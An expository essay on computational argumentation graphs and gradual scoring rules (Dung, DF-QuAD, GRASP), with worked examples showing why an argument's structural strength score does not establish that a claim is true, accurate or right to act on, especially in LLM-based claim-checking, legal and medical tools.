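# Mistaking the structural strength of an argument for truth or rightness

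## Argument graphs and the scores computed from them

Computational argumentation is a branch of artificial intelligence that represents a debate as a network called an argument graph. Each point in the graph is an argument, and each arrow shows that one argument counts against another (an attack) or in its favour (a support). A program can then compute each argument's structural strength, a number usually between 0 and 1 that measures how well the argument withstands the attacks recorded in the graph. In 2025 and 2026 researchers built tools in which a language model writes or extracts the arguments and a fixed formula scores them. They have tried these tools on factual claims, parliamentary debates, public policy, court cases and cancer treatment.

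The formula alone doesn't show that an argument scored 0.8 is probably true, or that people ought to do what it recommends, though readers may well take the score that way. This is because of what goes into the calculation, which is simple enough to do by hand.

### A dispute drawn as a graph

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, mention the claim that it is a good idea to drink milk when you have a cough. One argument supports the claim because milk is a traditional remedy, and another attacks it because no scientific study has confirmed the benefit. The graph has three points, one for the claim and one for each argument, with a support arrow and an attack arrow pointing to the claim.

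Now suppose someone at the table answers that there was a study and that she read about it last winter. Her remark is a counter-attack on the argument about missing studies, and it helps the claim only by weakening that argument. Argumentation researchers call this defence. The new arrow records that she made the remark and which argument she aimed it at, and it would look the same if the study did not exist.

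### Dung's framework

The modern field goes back to Dung's *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995). In Dung's framework, arguments are abstract items without content, and an argument's role depends only on which arguments it attacks and which attack it. A reasoner may accept an argument if she can defend it against everything that attacks it.

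An argument is acceptable with respect to a set S if, for every argument that attacks it, some member of S attacks that attacker. F(S) is the set of all arguments acceptable with respect to S. The grounded extension, Dung's most cautious answer to which arguments to accept, is the smallest set S for which F(S) = S. In a finite graph, one can build it by starting with the empty set and applying F repeatedly until the set stops changing.

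Dung's framework has no support arrows, so this example leaves the traditional remedy out of the milk dispute. The remark about last winter's study (*c*) attacks the argument about missing studies (*b*), which attacks the claim (*a*).

1. Start with the empty set. It attacks nothing and so defends nothing, which means that only arguments without attackers are acceptable. Here that is *c* alone.
2. Apply F to the set containing *c*. The only attacker of *a* is *b*, and *c* attacks *b*, so *a* comes in. Nothing attacks *c*, so *b* has no defence and stays out. The set is now *a* and *c*.
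3. Apply F again. The set does not change, so it is the grounded extension.

The milk claim is in. If *c* is removed, the grounded extension shrinks to *b* and the claim is out. If *c* stays but a fourth argument is added against it, for example that last winter's study was about honey, the claim is also out. Dung's stated aim was to give a scientific account of the old saying "The one who has the last word laughs best", and this chain fits the saying.

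In his own example, two people whose countries are at war argue over whose government is blocking negotiations. Each points out that the other's government refuses to recognise his own. These two arguments attack each other, so if the exchange stopped there, the grounded extension would be empty. Then one speaker adds that the other's government is a terrorist government, and nobody replies. Both of that speaker's arguments now enter the grounded extension, whether or not the accusation is fair.

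### From accept-or-reject to degrees

Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex (2005), in *Graduality in Argumentation*, object that dividing arguments into selected and not selected is too coarse for someone who has to choose among them, and they want more levels. One rule they discuss, which Besnard and Hunter proposed in 2001, gives an argument without attackers a value of 1. Any other argument gets 1 divided by the sum of 1 and its attackers' values. On the milk chain, *c* gets 1, *b* gets 0.5 and the claim gets about 0.67. The grounded extension accepted both the claim and *c*, but this rule ranks the claim, which needed a defender, below *c*, which has no attackers. It also leaves *b* with some weight, even though *b* is attacked.

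There is more than one sensible way to grade arguments. Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex describe a local approach, which looks at direct attackers, and a global approach, which counts whole lines of attack and defence. The two approaches disagree when one argument has a single attacker and another has two, one of which is itself under attack. The local approach ranks the first argument higher, while the global approach ranks the second higher because it has a defender. The rankings differ because the approaches rest on different ideas of what it means for an argument to hold up well, and neither ranking is a mistake.

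Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex also distinguish the value an argument has on its own from the value it gets through its interactions. Most current tools use both. An argument's base score is its value before its attackers and supporters affect it. A gradual semantics is a rule that computes a final strength for every argument from the graph and the base scores.

### The DF-QuAD rule

Many of the recent tools use a gradual semantics called DF-QuAD (discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate). Rago, Toni and colleagues introduced it in 2016, in *Discontinuity-Free Decision Support with Quantitative Argumentation Debates*, to repair an older rule that made scores jump suddenly. Under that rule, an opinion with very strong attackers and no supporters could score 0, and adding a single very weak supporter could raise its score to a fairly high value.

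DF-QuAD needs three numbers for each argument: its base score v₀, the combined strength of its attackers vₐ, and the combined strength of its supporters vₛ. Attackers with strengths v₁ to vₙ combine like this:

vₐ = 1 − (1 − v₁) × (1 − v₂) × … × (1 − vₙ)

With no attackers, vₐ is 0. Supporters combine in the same way to give vₛ. The final strength of the argument is then:

- v₀, if vₐ = vₛ
- v₀ − v₀ × (vₐ − vₛ), if vₐ is larger
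- v₀ + (1 − v₀) × (vₛ − vₐ), if vₛ is larger

If attack exceeds support, the base score falls by a fraction equal to the surplus. If support exceeds attack, the gap between the base score and 1 shrinks by a fraction equal to the surplus. The calculation starts at the outer edge of the graph, where arguments with no attackers or supporters keep their base scores, and works inward to the claim.

In the milk dispute, suppose the claim has a neutral base score of 0.5, the traditional remedy 0.4 and the missing studies 0.6. Attack exceeds support by 0.2, so the claim scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40. Adding the remark about last winter's study, with a strength of 0.5, lowers the argument about missing studies to 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Support now exceeds attack by 0.1, and the claim rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55.

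The claim has crossed the midpoint to 0.55, although nobody has looked for the study or learned anything about milk or coughs. Freedman and colleagues use the midpoint as the line between verdicts of "False" and "True". If the study turns out not to exist, the score stays at 0.55 until somebody deletes the remark or marks it down.

A base score can reflect the result of a check. If someone had searched for the study, found nothing and entered the remark at 0.05, the claim's score would have risen only from 0.40 to 0.415. But the check would have happened outside the formula, which processes researched and guessed numbers in the same way.

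The combination rule matters when several arguments attack or support the same claim. Rago, Toni and colleagues give the example of a design team deciding how to control the ventilation in a room, with every base score at 0.5. One argument for a central building system is that elderly occupants need simpler settings. Three objections attack this argument, including that the building is meant for young professionals. Three attackers at 0.5 combine to 0.875, which lowers the argument's score to about 0.06. The central system still scores 0.77, compared with 0.5 for letting occupants control the air themselves, because there are no objections to its other supporting argument, that it saves energy.

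Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics*, score political debates with quadratic energy, one alternative to DF-QuAD. This rule adds up the strengths of the supporters, subtracts those of the attackers, and converts the balance x into an effect of x² / (1 + x²), so small imbalances have very little effect. Under quadratic energy, the remark about the study raises the milk claim's score from 0.48 to 0.497. The score moves in the same direction as before but stays just under the midpoint.

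### Where base scores come from

Since arguments at the edge of the graph keep their base scores, the results depend heavily on who sets those scores. Freedman and colleagues ask a language model to rate each argument, without training it for the task, and concede that such ratings are quite subjective. Alfano and colleagues adjust the model's ratings using the probabilities it assigned to the words it produced, a measure of the model's confidence. Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, give every argument from a speech 0.2, because that value produced reasonable results in early trials. Rago, Čyras and Toni, in *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation*, drop base scores, which amounts to setting each one at 0.5.

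These are defensible starting points for research, but none of them checks whether an argument's facts are right. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) complain that systems of this kind compute verdicts from base scores and arrow types that nobody has verified.

### What the tools are for

Claim checking is the most direct use. In the system of Freedman and colleagues, a language model writes arguments for and against a claim. The system then rates the arguments, runs DF-QuAD and derives a verdict from the result. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) adds a third verdict, "Uncertain".

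Cunningham and colleagues use the same formula for a more modest purpose. They build one graph from a European Parliament debate and another from a machine-written summary of it, then compare the strength of each proposal in the two graphs. If a proposal met net opposition in the debate but shows net support in the summary, the summary has misrepresented the debate. The score seems well suited to this task because it measures the balance of recorded argument, which a summary ought to preserve.

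*OmouAI* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which a user debates a policy proposal with simulated stakeholders, experts and devil's advocates. The system computes a verdict on the proposal and on each goal the user has picked, such as one of the UN Sustainable Development Goals. The user can switch between DF-QuAD and quadratic energy during a session, so a remark like the one about last winter's study could raise a proposal's score above the midpoint under one setting but not the other.

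Han, Xiong and Ma (2026) come closest to a legal use in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, where they use DF-QuAD to predict, among other things, whether the petitioner wins a case in the US Supreme Court. They tested these predictions on past cases, and no court relies on the method. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) note broader proposals to use language models as legal decision assistants and even as first-instance decision-makers.

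*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) turns clinical guidelines into one argument graph for each treatment of glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. Many arguments have conditions. For example, one argument against a treatment applies if the patient scores below 50 on a standard scale of everyday functioning. For each patient, the program drops the arguments whose conditions fail, and the resulting strength at the root is the basis for a recommendation.

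This differs from the ventilation problem in the consequences of misreading the score. Occupants of a stuffy room will complain, and the building manager can change the system. A use is high-stakes when people act on the score, a wrong act does serious harm, and the harm is hard to undo or comes to light too late. Treatment for a brain tumour plainly qualifies, as do many court judgments and public policies, and the formula for the score is the same in all of these cases.

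### Four questions about one number

A user who looks at the milk claim's 0.55 may have any of four questions in mind.

She may want to know whether the claim is true, that is, whether milk eases a cough. Or she may be asking about factual accuracy, that is, whether last winter's study exists and found what the speaker remembers. Truth and factual accuracy often go together, but not always. Every cited study may be real and correctly reported even though the coughs would have cleared up without milk, and a true conclusion can rest on a made-up study.

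She may want to know what to do, which is a matter of normative correctness. Milk might soothe the cough and still be the wrong thing to give a child with a milk allergy. Or she may only wonder whether the argument will convince her family. Its persuasiveness depends on the family as much as on the argument.

To answer these questions she would need, respectively, a trial, a look at the source, a judgement about goals and risks, and some knowledge of her audience, whereas she can compute 0.55 from the graph and its base scores alone. Some builders of scoring systems acknowledge this limit. *GRASP* (Misra, Orvieto and colleagues, 2026), for example, states that strength in its ranking method does not mean truth, persuasiveness, rhetorical quality or human preference.

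Other work separates these questions less clearly. Han and colleagues apply the same DF-QuAD procedure to Supreme Court outcomes and to whether a reply on the forum ChangeMyView changed the original poster's mind. *Have You Been Convinced?* (2026) also uses graph strengths to detect persuasion on that forum. In OmouAI, Vasileiou and colleagues combine the questions in a single graph. They label each argument as empirical, predictive or normative. A simulated stakeholder rates the empirical and predictive arguments by the evidence it finds for them, and the normative ones by how well they match its values. Both kinds of rating then go into the same formula, so a policy's final score of 0.55 may reflect partly evidence and partly the simulated stakeholder's values.

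## What a structural score measures

GRASP, a ranking method by Misra and colleagues, is a useful case because its designers explain what its scores mean and what they leave out. They built it because language models that read a whole debate and rank its arguments often rank them very differently from one another. In GRASP, the language model, called the judge model, only answers small questions about one pair of arguments at a time, and a fixed formula turns the answers into a ranking.

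### From pairs of arguments to scores

For every ordered pair of arguments, the judge model rates how strongly the first attacks the second, from 0 to 1. The ratings fill the attack matrix W, where Wᵢⱼ is the strength of argument i's attack on argument j. The program then multiplies this matrix by itself to get the defence matrix, D = W². If k attacks i at 0.8 and i attacks j at 0.5, then k defends j at 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If k also attacks other attackers of j, the program adds the products.

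The score of argument j is:

sⱼ = (1 + β × Σ Dₖⱼsₖ) / (1 + α × Σ Wᵢⱼsᵢ)

The sum on the bottom adds up the attacks on j, each multiplied by the attacker's score, so an attacker with a low score lowers j's score less. The sum on top does the same for j's defenders. The constants α and β set how much attack and defence count. Since the scores depend on one another, the program starts them all at 1 and applies the formula to every argument repeatedly until the scores stop changing. In the main experiments, each round also keeps a tenth of the old score, which steadies the calculation without changing the possible final scores.

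GRASP's formula has no base scores, so a doubt about an argument counts only if it appears as an attack. In DF-QuAD, by contrast, a user can give a dubious argument a low base score.

Misra and colleagues work through an example with four arguments, and the milk dispute fits it well. The argument about missing studies attacks the milk claim at full strength. The remark about last winter's study attacks the missing-studies argument, also at full strength. Finally, the objection that the winter study was about honey attacks the remark, but only at 0.3. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the scores develop like this:

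| | Milk claim | Missing studies | Winter study | Honey objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Round 1 | 0.750 | 0.575 | 0.769 | 1.000 |
| Round 2 | 0.879 | 0.650 | 0.769 | 1.000 |
| Round 3 | 0.839 | 0.650 | 0.769 | 1.000 |

The scores stop changing after round 3. The milk claim's final score is (1 + 0.5 × 0.769) / (1 + 0.650) = 0.839, where 0.769 is its defender's score and 0.650 is its attacker's.

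The honey objection scores highest because nobody attacked it. With no attackers, both sums are empty and the score is exactly 1. The objection could be a lie or a joke and still score 1, and the other three scores would stay the same as long as the judge model rated its attack at 0.3.

A score can exceed 1, however. Without the honey objection, and with β = 0.6 as in the main experiments, the remark about the winter study has no attackers and scores 1, while the milk claim it defends scores 1.6 / 1.5, or about 1.07. If three people make the same remark, the claim scores 2.24, even if all three read the same newspaper article. So a claim can score higher after an objection and some replies than it would have if nobody had objected.

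### Structural sufficiency

The name Misra and colleagues give to the property behind these scores is structural sufficiency. They define it as a yes-or-no matter: an argument is structurally sufficient if every argument that attacks it in the graph has at least one attacker of its own. They draw four axioms from the definition:

- Attack sensitivity: an argument fails if it has an attacker that nothing in the graph attacks.
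- Defence reinstatement: attacking an attacker neutralises its attack.
- Structural locality: an argument can only affect arguments that it reaches by following the arrows.
- Baseline sufficiency: an argument without attackers passes.

Under the last axiom, a lack of replies counts in an argument's favour, even if everyone thought the argument was not worth answering or somebody added it just before the discussion ended.

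Structural sufficiency is a narrower version of an older idea, global sufficiency, which requires an argument to answer the objections people could reasonably anticipate, including those nobody has raised. For example, most coughs clear up by themselves, so recovering after drinking milk is very little evidence that milk cures coughs. If nobody in the discussion mentions this, the claim about milk can still be structurally sufficient, but it isn't globally sufficient until someone answers the objection. Structural sufficiency has the advantage that a program can check it, whereas checking global sufficiency requires someone to decide which unspoken objections are reasonable.

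Different structural notions can disagree, as the milk example shows. Without the numbers, the example is a chain in which d (honey) attacks c (the winter study), c attacks b (missing studies), and b attacks a (the milk claim). The only attacker of a is b, and c attacks b, so a is structurally sufficient. The only attacker of b is c, and d attacks c, so b, the objection to the milk claim, is structurally sufficient too.

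Dung's grounded extension gives a different result, since it contains d and b but not the milk claim. The results differ because the definition of structural sufficiency covers only two steps back along the chain, while the grounded extension depends on the whole chain.

The GRASP score can rank the milk claim above or below the argument about missing studies, depending on the judge model's rating of the honey objection. When that rating is 0.3, the claim scores 0.839 and the missing-studies argument scores 0.650. With the objection at full strength, the claim drops to 0.625 and the missing-studies argument rises to 1, which is the order the grounded extension would suggest. The order switches when the rating passes about 0.51. So even the modest statement that one argument is structurally stronger than another depends on the choice of rule and on a language model's rating.

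### Agreement between judges

The main evidence for GRASP is that it makes judge models agree. Misra and colleagues had five language models write 7,000 arguments on 50 debate motions, such as abolishing the minimum wage. The models wrote 40 arguments per motion independently of one another. The rest came from 250 debates of 20 arguments each, in which a model argued against itself over ten turns. Six judge models then ranked the arguments.

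The study compared rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical, and a tau of 0 means they agree no more than chance would predict.

| Method | Pools | Multi-turn debates |
|---|---|---|
| The judge ranks the arguments directly | 0.337 | 0.309 |
| The same, after reading a definition of structural sufficiency | 0.393 | 0.064 |
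| GRASP | 0.623 | 0.626 |

Two judges agreed on about two thirds of pairs when they ranked arguments directly, and on about four fifths with GRASP. Telling the judges what to look for didn't produce this gain, and in the multi-turn debates it made agreement much worse. The gain is smaller at the top of the list, where users are most likely to look. In the pools, the average overlap between two judges' top three arguments rose from 39% to 51%.

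This result concerns reliability, meaning that different measurers get the same answer. Validity is the separate question of whether the answer tracks what people want to know. If the six judges ranked arguments by counting their letters, they would agree perfectly, with a tau of 1, but the ranking would be worthless for nearly every purpose. Some reliability is necessary, since at most one of six conflicting rankings can be right. But six judges can also agree because they make the same mistake, and language models that learned from similar text may well do so.

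In one pool, on a motion to give young people's votes more weight, an argument claimed that secure blockchain-based voting platforms could handle the change because such technology already supports complex voting rules in pilot programmes. Under GRASP, four of the six judges ranked it first out of 40, one ranked it second and one third. When the same judges ranked the arguments directly, it came between 17th and 39th. Misra and colleagues treat such cases as a success for their method, and they are right about consistency. But nobody looked up the pilot programmes, and a reader can't tell which ones the argument refers to because the model that wrote it was told not to include citations.

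The argument did so well because the attacks on it were weak on average. By one judge's ratings it had 17 attackers, but their attacks averaged only 0.17. GRASP generally ranks arguments higher when the total attack on them is lower. Misra and colleagues compared its rankings with the total attack on each argument, which is the sum of the argument's column in W. The correlation was −0.955 in the pools and −0.960 in the multi-turn debates, where −1 would mean exactly reversed order. Sorting the arguments by total attack, without the defence matrix, would therefore give nearly the same list. Defence matters more on small artificial graphs. When Misra and colleagues tested whether rankings of these graphs met conditions that follow from structural sufficiency, switching defence off raised the share of broken conditions from 0.3% to 7.1%.

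In debates like these, a high GRASP score mostly means that the other arguments in the collection don't attack this one much. It may be hard to refute, but it may also be vague, or be about voting software while most of the other arguments are about something else.

When judges ranked directly, their rankings barely correlated with total attack. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for four older models, including GPT-4o. The study compared the models' rankings with scores from QuAD, a close relative of DF-QuAD. On one set of debates, the average correlation was 0.11 when the models were simply asked for a ranking, and 0.46 when they were given worked examples with step-by-step reasoning. This means that these models don't rely mainly on the structure that the formulas use when they are simply asked to rank a debate.

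GRASP is also used with settings that its convergence proof doesn't cover. Misra and colleagues prove that the scores settle on a single answer, from any starting values between 0 and 2, if α is no larger than 1 divided by four times the greatest total attack on any argument, and β meets a matching limit based on total defence. In a debate about breaking up technology monopolies, one argument has 12 attackers with an average strength of 0.64, a total of about 7.7. The theorem therefore covers values of α up to about 0.03, but the experiments use 1. Misra and colleagues explain that the theorem describes a worst case and that they treat α and β as settings to tune. The scores still settle in the four-argument example, which is also outside the limit, and they did so in every artificial graph the researchers tried. This is decent practical evidence that the calculation will stop, but it doesn't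 prove that a dense debate has only one possible set of final scores.

### Logical, dialectical and rhetorical strength

A structural score mostly reflects a lack of recorded attacks, which raises the question of what kind of strength it measures. In *Philosophical reflections on Argument Strength and Gradual Acceptability*, Prakken classifies kinds of argument strength based on Aristotle's distinction between logic, dialectic and rhetoric.

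Logical strength has two parts. Inferential strength is how well an argument's premises support its conclusion, taking the argument alone. Contextual strength is how well the conclusion holds up among all relevant arguments. Dialectical strength is how well someone has defended the argument in a critical discussion, and how open it still is to challenge. Rhetorical strength is the argument's capacity to persuade an audience, which Prakken regards as essentially psychological.

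GRASP measures a limited form of contextual strength, since it considers only the recorded arguments and not all the relevant ones. Inferential strength affects the score only indirectly, if a gap between premises and conclusion leads the judge model to rate an attack highly. Misra and colleagues call structural sufficiency a dialectical notion, which seems fair in the everyday sense of the word, since it is about attack and defence. But Prakken argues that calculations on a fixed set of arguments are "not truly dialectical". In a discussion, people can bring up new arguments under rules that determine who may do so and when, and a formula applied to a finished graph can't take this into account.

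Prakken (2024), in *An Abstract and Structured Account of Dialectical Argument Strength*, measures an argument's dialectical strength by the number of ways someone could successfully attack it by adding to the graph. He notes that many decision-makers already think this way and justify their decisions as sparsely as possible to reduce the chance of a successful appeal. The person who defends milk by recalling a study does the opposite. Her remark raises the claim's contextual score, but it also lets others ask whether she remembers the study correctly, how many people took part, and whether the participants drank milk.

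Prakken shows that most principles proposed for argument strength fail for dialectical strength. One such principle is that fewer attackers make an argument stronger. Suppose one argument has a single attacker that nobody can dispute, and another has two attackers that are both open to dispute. By this principle, the first argument is stronger, but only the second can recover, if someone answers both of its attackers.

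Even contextual strength depends on what the arrows mean, particularly the support arrows in rules such as DF-QuAD. In an example from Prakken, John argues that Nixon was a pacifist because he was a Quaker. Mary supports John by saying that Nixon regularly attended a Quaker church, and Bob replies that Nixon only went to please his wife. Whether Bob's reply should weaken John's argument depends on the audience. If they already accepted that Nixon was a Quaker, it is hard to see why Mary's poor support should count against John. If they wanted proof, Bob's reply matters. DF-QuAD lowers John's score in both cases because its calculation doesn't include the audience.

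Contextual and rhetorical strength can also conflict. Speakers often raise an objection to their own argument and answer it before the audience can think of it. This can make the argument more persuasive, but many gradual semantics follow a principle called void precedence, under which an argument without attackers always ranks above an argument with attackers, even if those attackers are answered. Prakken cites a proof that the two ideas are incompatible. In GRASP, however, the milk claim with one answered objection scored 1.07, while an argument with no objections scores 1, so its formula allows an answered objection to raise a score. Misra and colleagues tested whether GRASP's scores are related to what persuades people.

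### Do higher scores go with persuasion?

Misra and colleagues started with 78,376 online debates in which readers had voted on which side was more convincing. They removed forfeits, ties and debates with few votes, which left 6,967. They used 1,250 of these to choose settings and tested GRASP on the other 5,717. For each debate, they added up the scores of each side's arguments and predicted that the side with the higher total had won.

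The predictions were right 49.3% of the time, about the same as chance. The side opposing the motion won 59% of the 6,967 debates, so always predicting a win for that side would probably have done better. The correlation between the difference in scores and the margin of the vote was −0.009. Simpler structural rules, including Besnard and Hunter's, were right about 51% of the time.

This is good evidence that nobody should use this system to predict who wins a debate, but weaker evidence that structure and persuasion are unrelated. Misra and colleagues built the graphs with RoBERTa-large-MNLI, which detects contradictions between pieces of text and is older and much smaller than the judge models in their main experiment. But two arguments can attack each other without contradicting each other. The honey objection, for example, doesn't deny that there was a study. If the graphs were mostly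 noise, the predictions would be at chance even if structure mattered a lot. Adding up scores by side is also crude, since a voter may decide based on one excellent argument.

*Have You Been Convinced?*, a study of the forum ChangeMyView, avoids some of these problems. It covers 384 discussions, and in 202 of them the original poster marked a reply as having changed their mind. The researchers used newer language models to extract supports as well as attacks, and they tracked the strength of a single claim, the original poster's opinion. If that strength moved by at least 0.3 from its starting value, they predicted that the poster had changed their mind.

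One measure of success was AUC, the probability that a system ranks a random discussion in which someone changed their mind above a random one in which no one did. Random guessing would score 0.5. The best version, which gave every argument the same starting strength, scored 0.564, with a 95% interval from 0.503 to 0.618. Basing the starting strengths on rated quality lowered the AUC to about 0.47.

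The researchers' own figures don't really support their description of this as moderately better than their baselines. They trained a simple statistical model on four features of the graph: direct attacks on the main claim, total attacks, the ratio of supports to attacks, and the number of arrows pointing at the main claim. It reached an AUC of 0.587. On F1, the other main measure, the best version scored 0.568 and the simple model 0.564. A program that answered "persuaded" every time would get an F1 of about 0.69, because slightly more than half of the posters were persuaded.

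The remaining connection between the shape of a discussion and its outcome seems faint, and simple counts pick it up at least as well as a gradual semantics does. The researchers give two reasons for the weak result. Most discussions contained far more supports than attacks, so the attacks were outweighed, and tripling the weight of every attack barely helped. In long chains, the effect of a distant attack also faded before it reached the main claim. But one devastating reply deep in a thread can change a human reader's mind on its own.

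### Do people judge strength as the formulas do?

Judging an argument to be strong is different from being persuaded by it, and some researchers report a better match on judgements of strength. Sanayei and colleagues write that they chose QuAD partly because its principles align closely with human judgements. Cramer and Guillaume (2019), in *Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks*, gave people twelve sets of three to eight arguments from a fictional scenario, with a drawing of the attacks. Dung's grounded semantics and a variant called CF2 predicted the participants' answers better than the other semantics in the study. This is evidence that people can follow chains of attack and defence. The result doesn't carry over to structural sufficiency, because structural sufficiency accepts the milk claim in the four-argument chain and the grounded extension rejects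 it.

The evidence for the statement about QuAD is more mixed than the statement suggests. It comes from *Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics* (Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic, 2022), in which 98 master's students in Belgrade rated arguments on a four-point scale. All the students read the arguments, and some also saw the graph. The examples contained attacks but no supports, and the study tested general principles, not the scores of any particular rule.

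| Principle | Text only | Text and graph |
|---|---|---|
| An argument without attackers beats one with attackers | 47% | 73% |
| An argument without attackers gets the top rating | 39% | 57% |
| The same structure gets the same ranking, whatever the content | 25% | 64% |

The last row matters most here because a purely structural score depends on that assumption. In one task, two historians disagree about the nationality of a painter's only wife, and both contradict a man named Roger, who says that the painter had several. In another, two detectives disagree about a murder weapon, and both contradict a son who says that his mother is innocent. The two tasks have the same graph. Students who only read the text usually didn't treat such pairs alike, and they had reason not to, since they know things about sons and detectives that aren't in the graph.

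People's answers came much closer to the principles when they could see the graph. Vesic and colleagues think the graph helped them reason better. People may also have inferred from the graph which answer the experimenters had in mind, especially since they had just completed a tutorial on attacks. The percentages are consistent with both explanations.

*Human Compliance with Normative Principles in Argumentation* (Petrović, Teovanović and colleagues, 2024) tested defence with 1,048 people from the UK and the US, using only three arguments. Argument A was that it wouldn't rain that day, B was that the clouds meant it would, and C was that they were cumulus clouds, which don't produce rain. C defends A by attacking B, which attacks A, so the semantics in the study would rate A above B, and C at least as high as A. Only 10% to 17% of participants, depending on the group, rated the arguments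 this way, and seeing the argument graph made no significant difference.

People who saw only the text rated C 4.14 on average, B 3.16 and A 2.30, on a scale from 1 to 5. A, the defended claim, came last, whereas GRASP's main settings would put it first on the same chain with every attack at full strength. Petrović and colleagues suggest that participants may have rated A lower because it gives no reason for its conclusion, or because they thought an attack on B weakens B without restoring A. If they were looking for a reason, they were judging inferential strength, which the formula doesn't measure.

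Content mattered too. Another group read three arguments that had the same structure but were about natural and lab-produced water. In this version, C says that the two are chemically identical. C's average dropped to 3.67, although no argument attacked it in either version.

In the newest study in this line, *Human compliance with computational argumentation principles*, Teovanović, Vesic and Yun (2026) again found that graphs increased people's compliance with some principles, but not with the new ones they added, including the one about defence. A short tutorial on argumentation theory improved performance on several principles. People can evidently learn to judge arguments by the principles behind the formulas, but a user who hasn't been taught them may take "strong" to mean something quite different.

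## Does surviving attack show that a claim is true?

One thing a user may take "strong" to mean is "probably true". Anyone who reads a high score this way is relying on an argument like the following:

1. The claim has met the objections on record.
2. The record includes the serious objections.
3. Claims that meet every serious objection are usually true.
4. So the claim is probably true.

A scoring formula is relevant only to the first line. The second is about the people who argued, and the third is about how well the results of argument match the facts.

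John Stuart Mill defended this reasoning in *On Liberty* (1859), where he held that we may rely on an opinion if everyone has had the chance to refute it and nobody has. Dutilh Novaes (2023) names Mill as the famous defender of an optimistic view of argument, on which people change their minds, and rightly so, when they hear compelling arguments. Dutilh Novaes thinks this happens only under favourable social conditions. Mill also required that the invitation to object stay open to the whole world. A graph of one evening's debate, or of forty arguments by language models, falls far short of that requirement.

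In a criminal court, surviving attack comes closer to showing that a claim is true, because a prosecutor has the job of finding the best objections. The defence needs only to answer them. *On the Graded Acceptability of Arguments in Abstract and Instantiated Argumentation* (Grossi and Modgil, 2018) describes a suspect who is presumed innocent until someone argues that he had both opportunity and motive. One reply offers an alibi and another disputes the motive. The presumption of innocence is better defended with both replies than with the alibi alone. Besnard and Hunter's rule gives the same ranking, scoring the presumption 0.67 with one reply and 0.75 with two.

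### Two suspects, one graph

Suppose Adam and Brian face trial for separate burglaries. In each case the prosecution argues from opportunity and motive, a sister says that her brother was at home, and a bank statement suggests that he didn't need the money. Adam was at home, but Brian was in the victim's house and his sister is lying. The two graphs have the same four arguments and three attacks, so "Adam is innocent" and "Brian is innocent" both score 0.75.

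The same holds for any rule that computes scores as a function f(G, w), where G is the graph and w contains the base scores and any weights on the arrows. If two debates have the same G and w, f returns the same scores for both, even if a claim is true in one debate and its counterpart is false in the other. Grossi and Modgil write that their theory of justification "relies solely on the structure" of the graph. They see this as an advantage because the theory can rank arguments when nobody has supplied outside information about their strength.

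The invariance argument proves that a high score can't guarantee truth, but a high score can still be evidence of it. A medical test that gives some healthy patients a positive result is still useful if sick patients test positive much more often. Likewise, surviving criticism is evidence that a claim is true if true claims survive more often than false ones. Suppose half of a set of claims are true, and critics find an unanswerable objection to 90% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones. Then 90% of the surviving claims are true. If the critics find one for only 20% of the false claims, the figure drops to about 53%. Nobody can work out from the graph how often critics find such objections to true and false claims.

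Content can enter the calculation through the base scores, but the result then tracks truth only as far as whoever set those scores did. Suppose the police check both alibis and rate Adam's at 0.9 and Brian's at 0.1. Under DF-QuAD, with the presumption of innocence at 0.5, the prosecution's case at 0.8 and the bank statement at 0.5, Adam's innocence scores 0.48 and Brian's 0.32. The scores differ in the right direction only because the police found out who was lying. If a language model rates the sisters' statements by their wording, both alibis may well get the same base score, and then the brothers get the same final score again. Weights on the arrows have the same limit.

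The formula can give the wrong result even when its inputs are good. Adam is innocent and has a solid alibi, yet his score is below 0.5, the midpoint that Freedman and colleagues use to separate "True" from "False". Under DF-QuAD, defending a claim against an attack can at best restore its base score. To rise above 0.5, Adam would need an argument that directly supports his innocence, which a court wouldn't ask of him.

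### Objections that nobody raised

During the milk dispute, an uncle remarks that until 1950 Swiss hospitals gave warm milk to every patient with a cough. Suppose this is false. Nobody at the table knows anything about Swiss hospitals or has plans that depend on them, so nobody challenges the remark. Because it has no attackers, none of the scoring rules lowers its score.

Tobacco companies spent decades paying people to attack the true claim that smoking causes lung cancer. The number of objections to a claim depends on whether it is false, but also on who cares about it, what they know and what they stand to lose. A lack of objections is good evidence for a claim when capable people have looked for them, but if nobody has looked, it is almost no evidence.

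Debate is a way to train AI systems in which two copies of a model argue before a judge. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Beth Barnes says that a win is evidence for an answer only if the losing side argued reasonably and raised all the relevant criticisms. The hope is that models will learn to do this if developers train them to win debates for long enough. In most of this field's argument tools, the objections don't come from models trained this way.

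Some truths may also be easier to attack than some falsehoods. The LessWrong post *briefly thinking through some analogs of debate* observes that a true conclusion sometimes takes longer to explain than a false one, and a longer explanation has more places to attack. Long arguments do deserve more doubt when their steps are uncertain. If each step has an independent 90% chance of being right, a two-step argument has an 81% chance of being right at every step, and a five-step argument only 59%. But an audience with patience for only three steps may also reject a twelve-step argument in which every step is certain.

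### How often do survivors turn out true?

If the record does include the serious objections, whether surviving claims are usually true depends on what "serious" means. If serious objections include any fact that would refute the claim, even one nobody has discovered, surviving claims are true almost by definition, but nobody can tell whether the record is complete. If they include only objections that informed people could have raised at the time, people can check the record, but true claims will sometimes fail.

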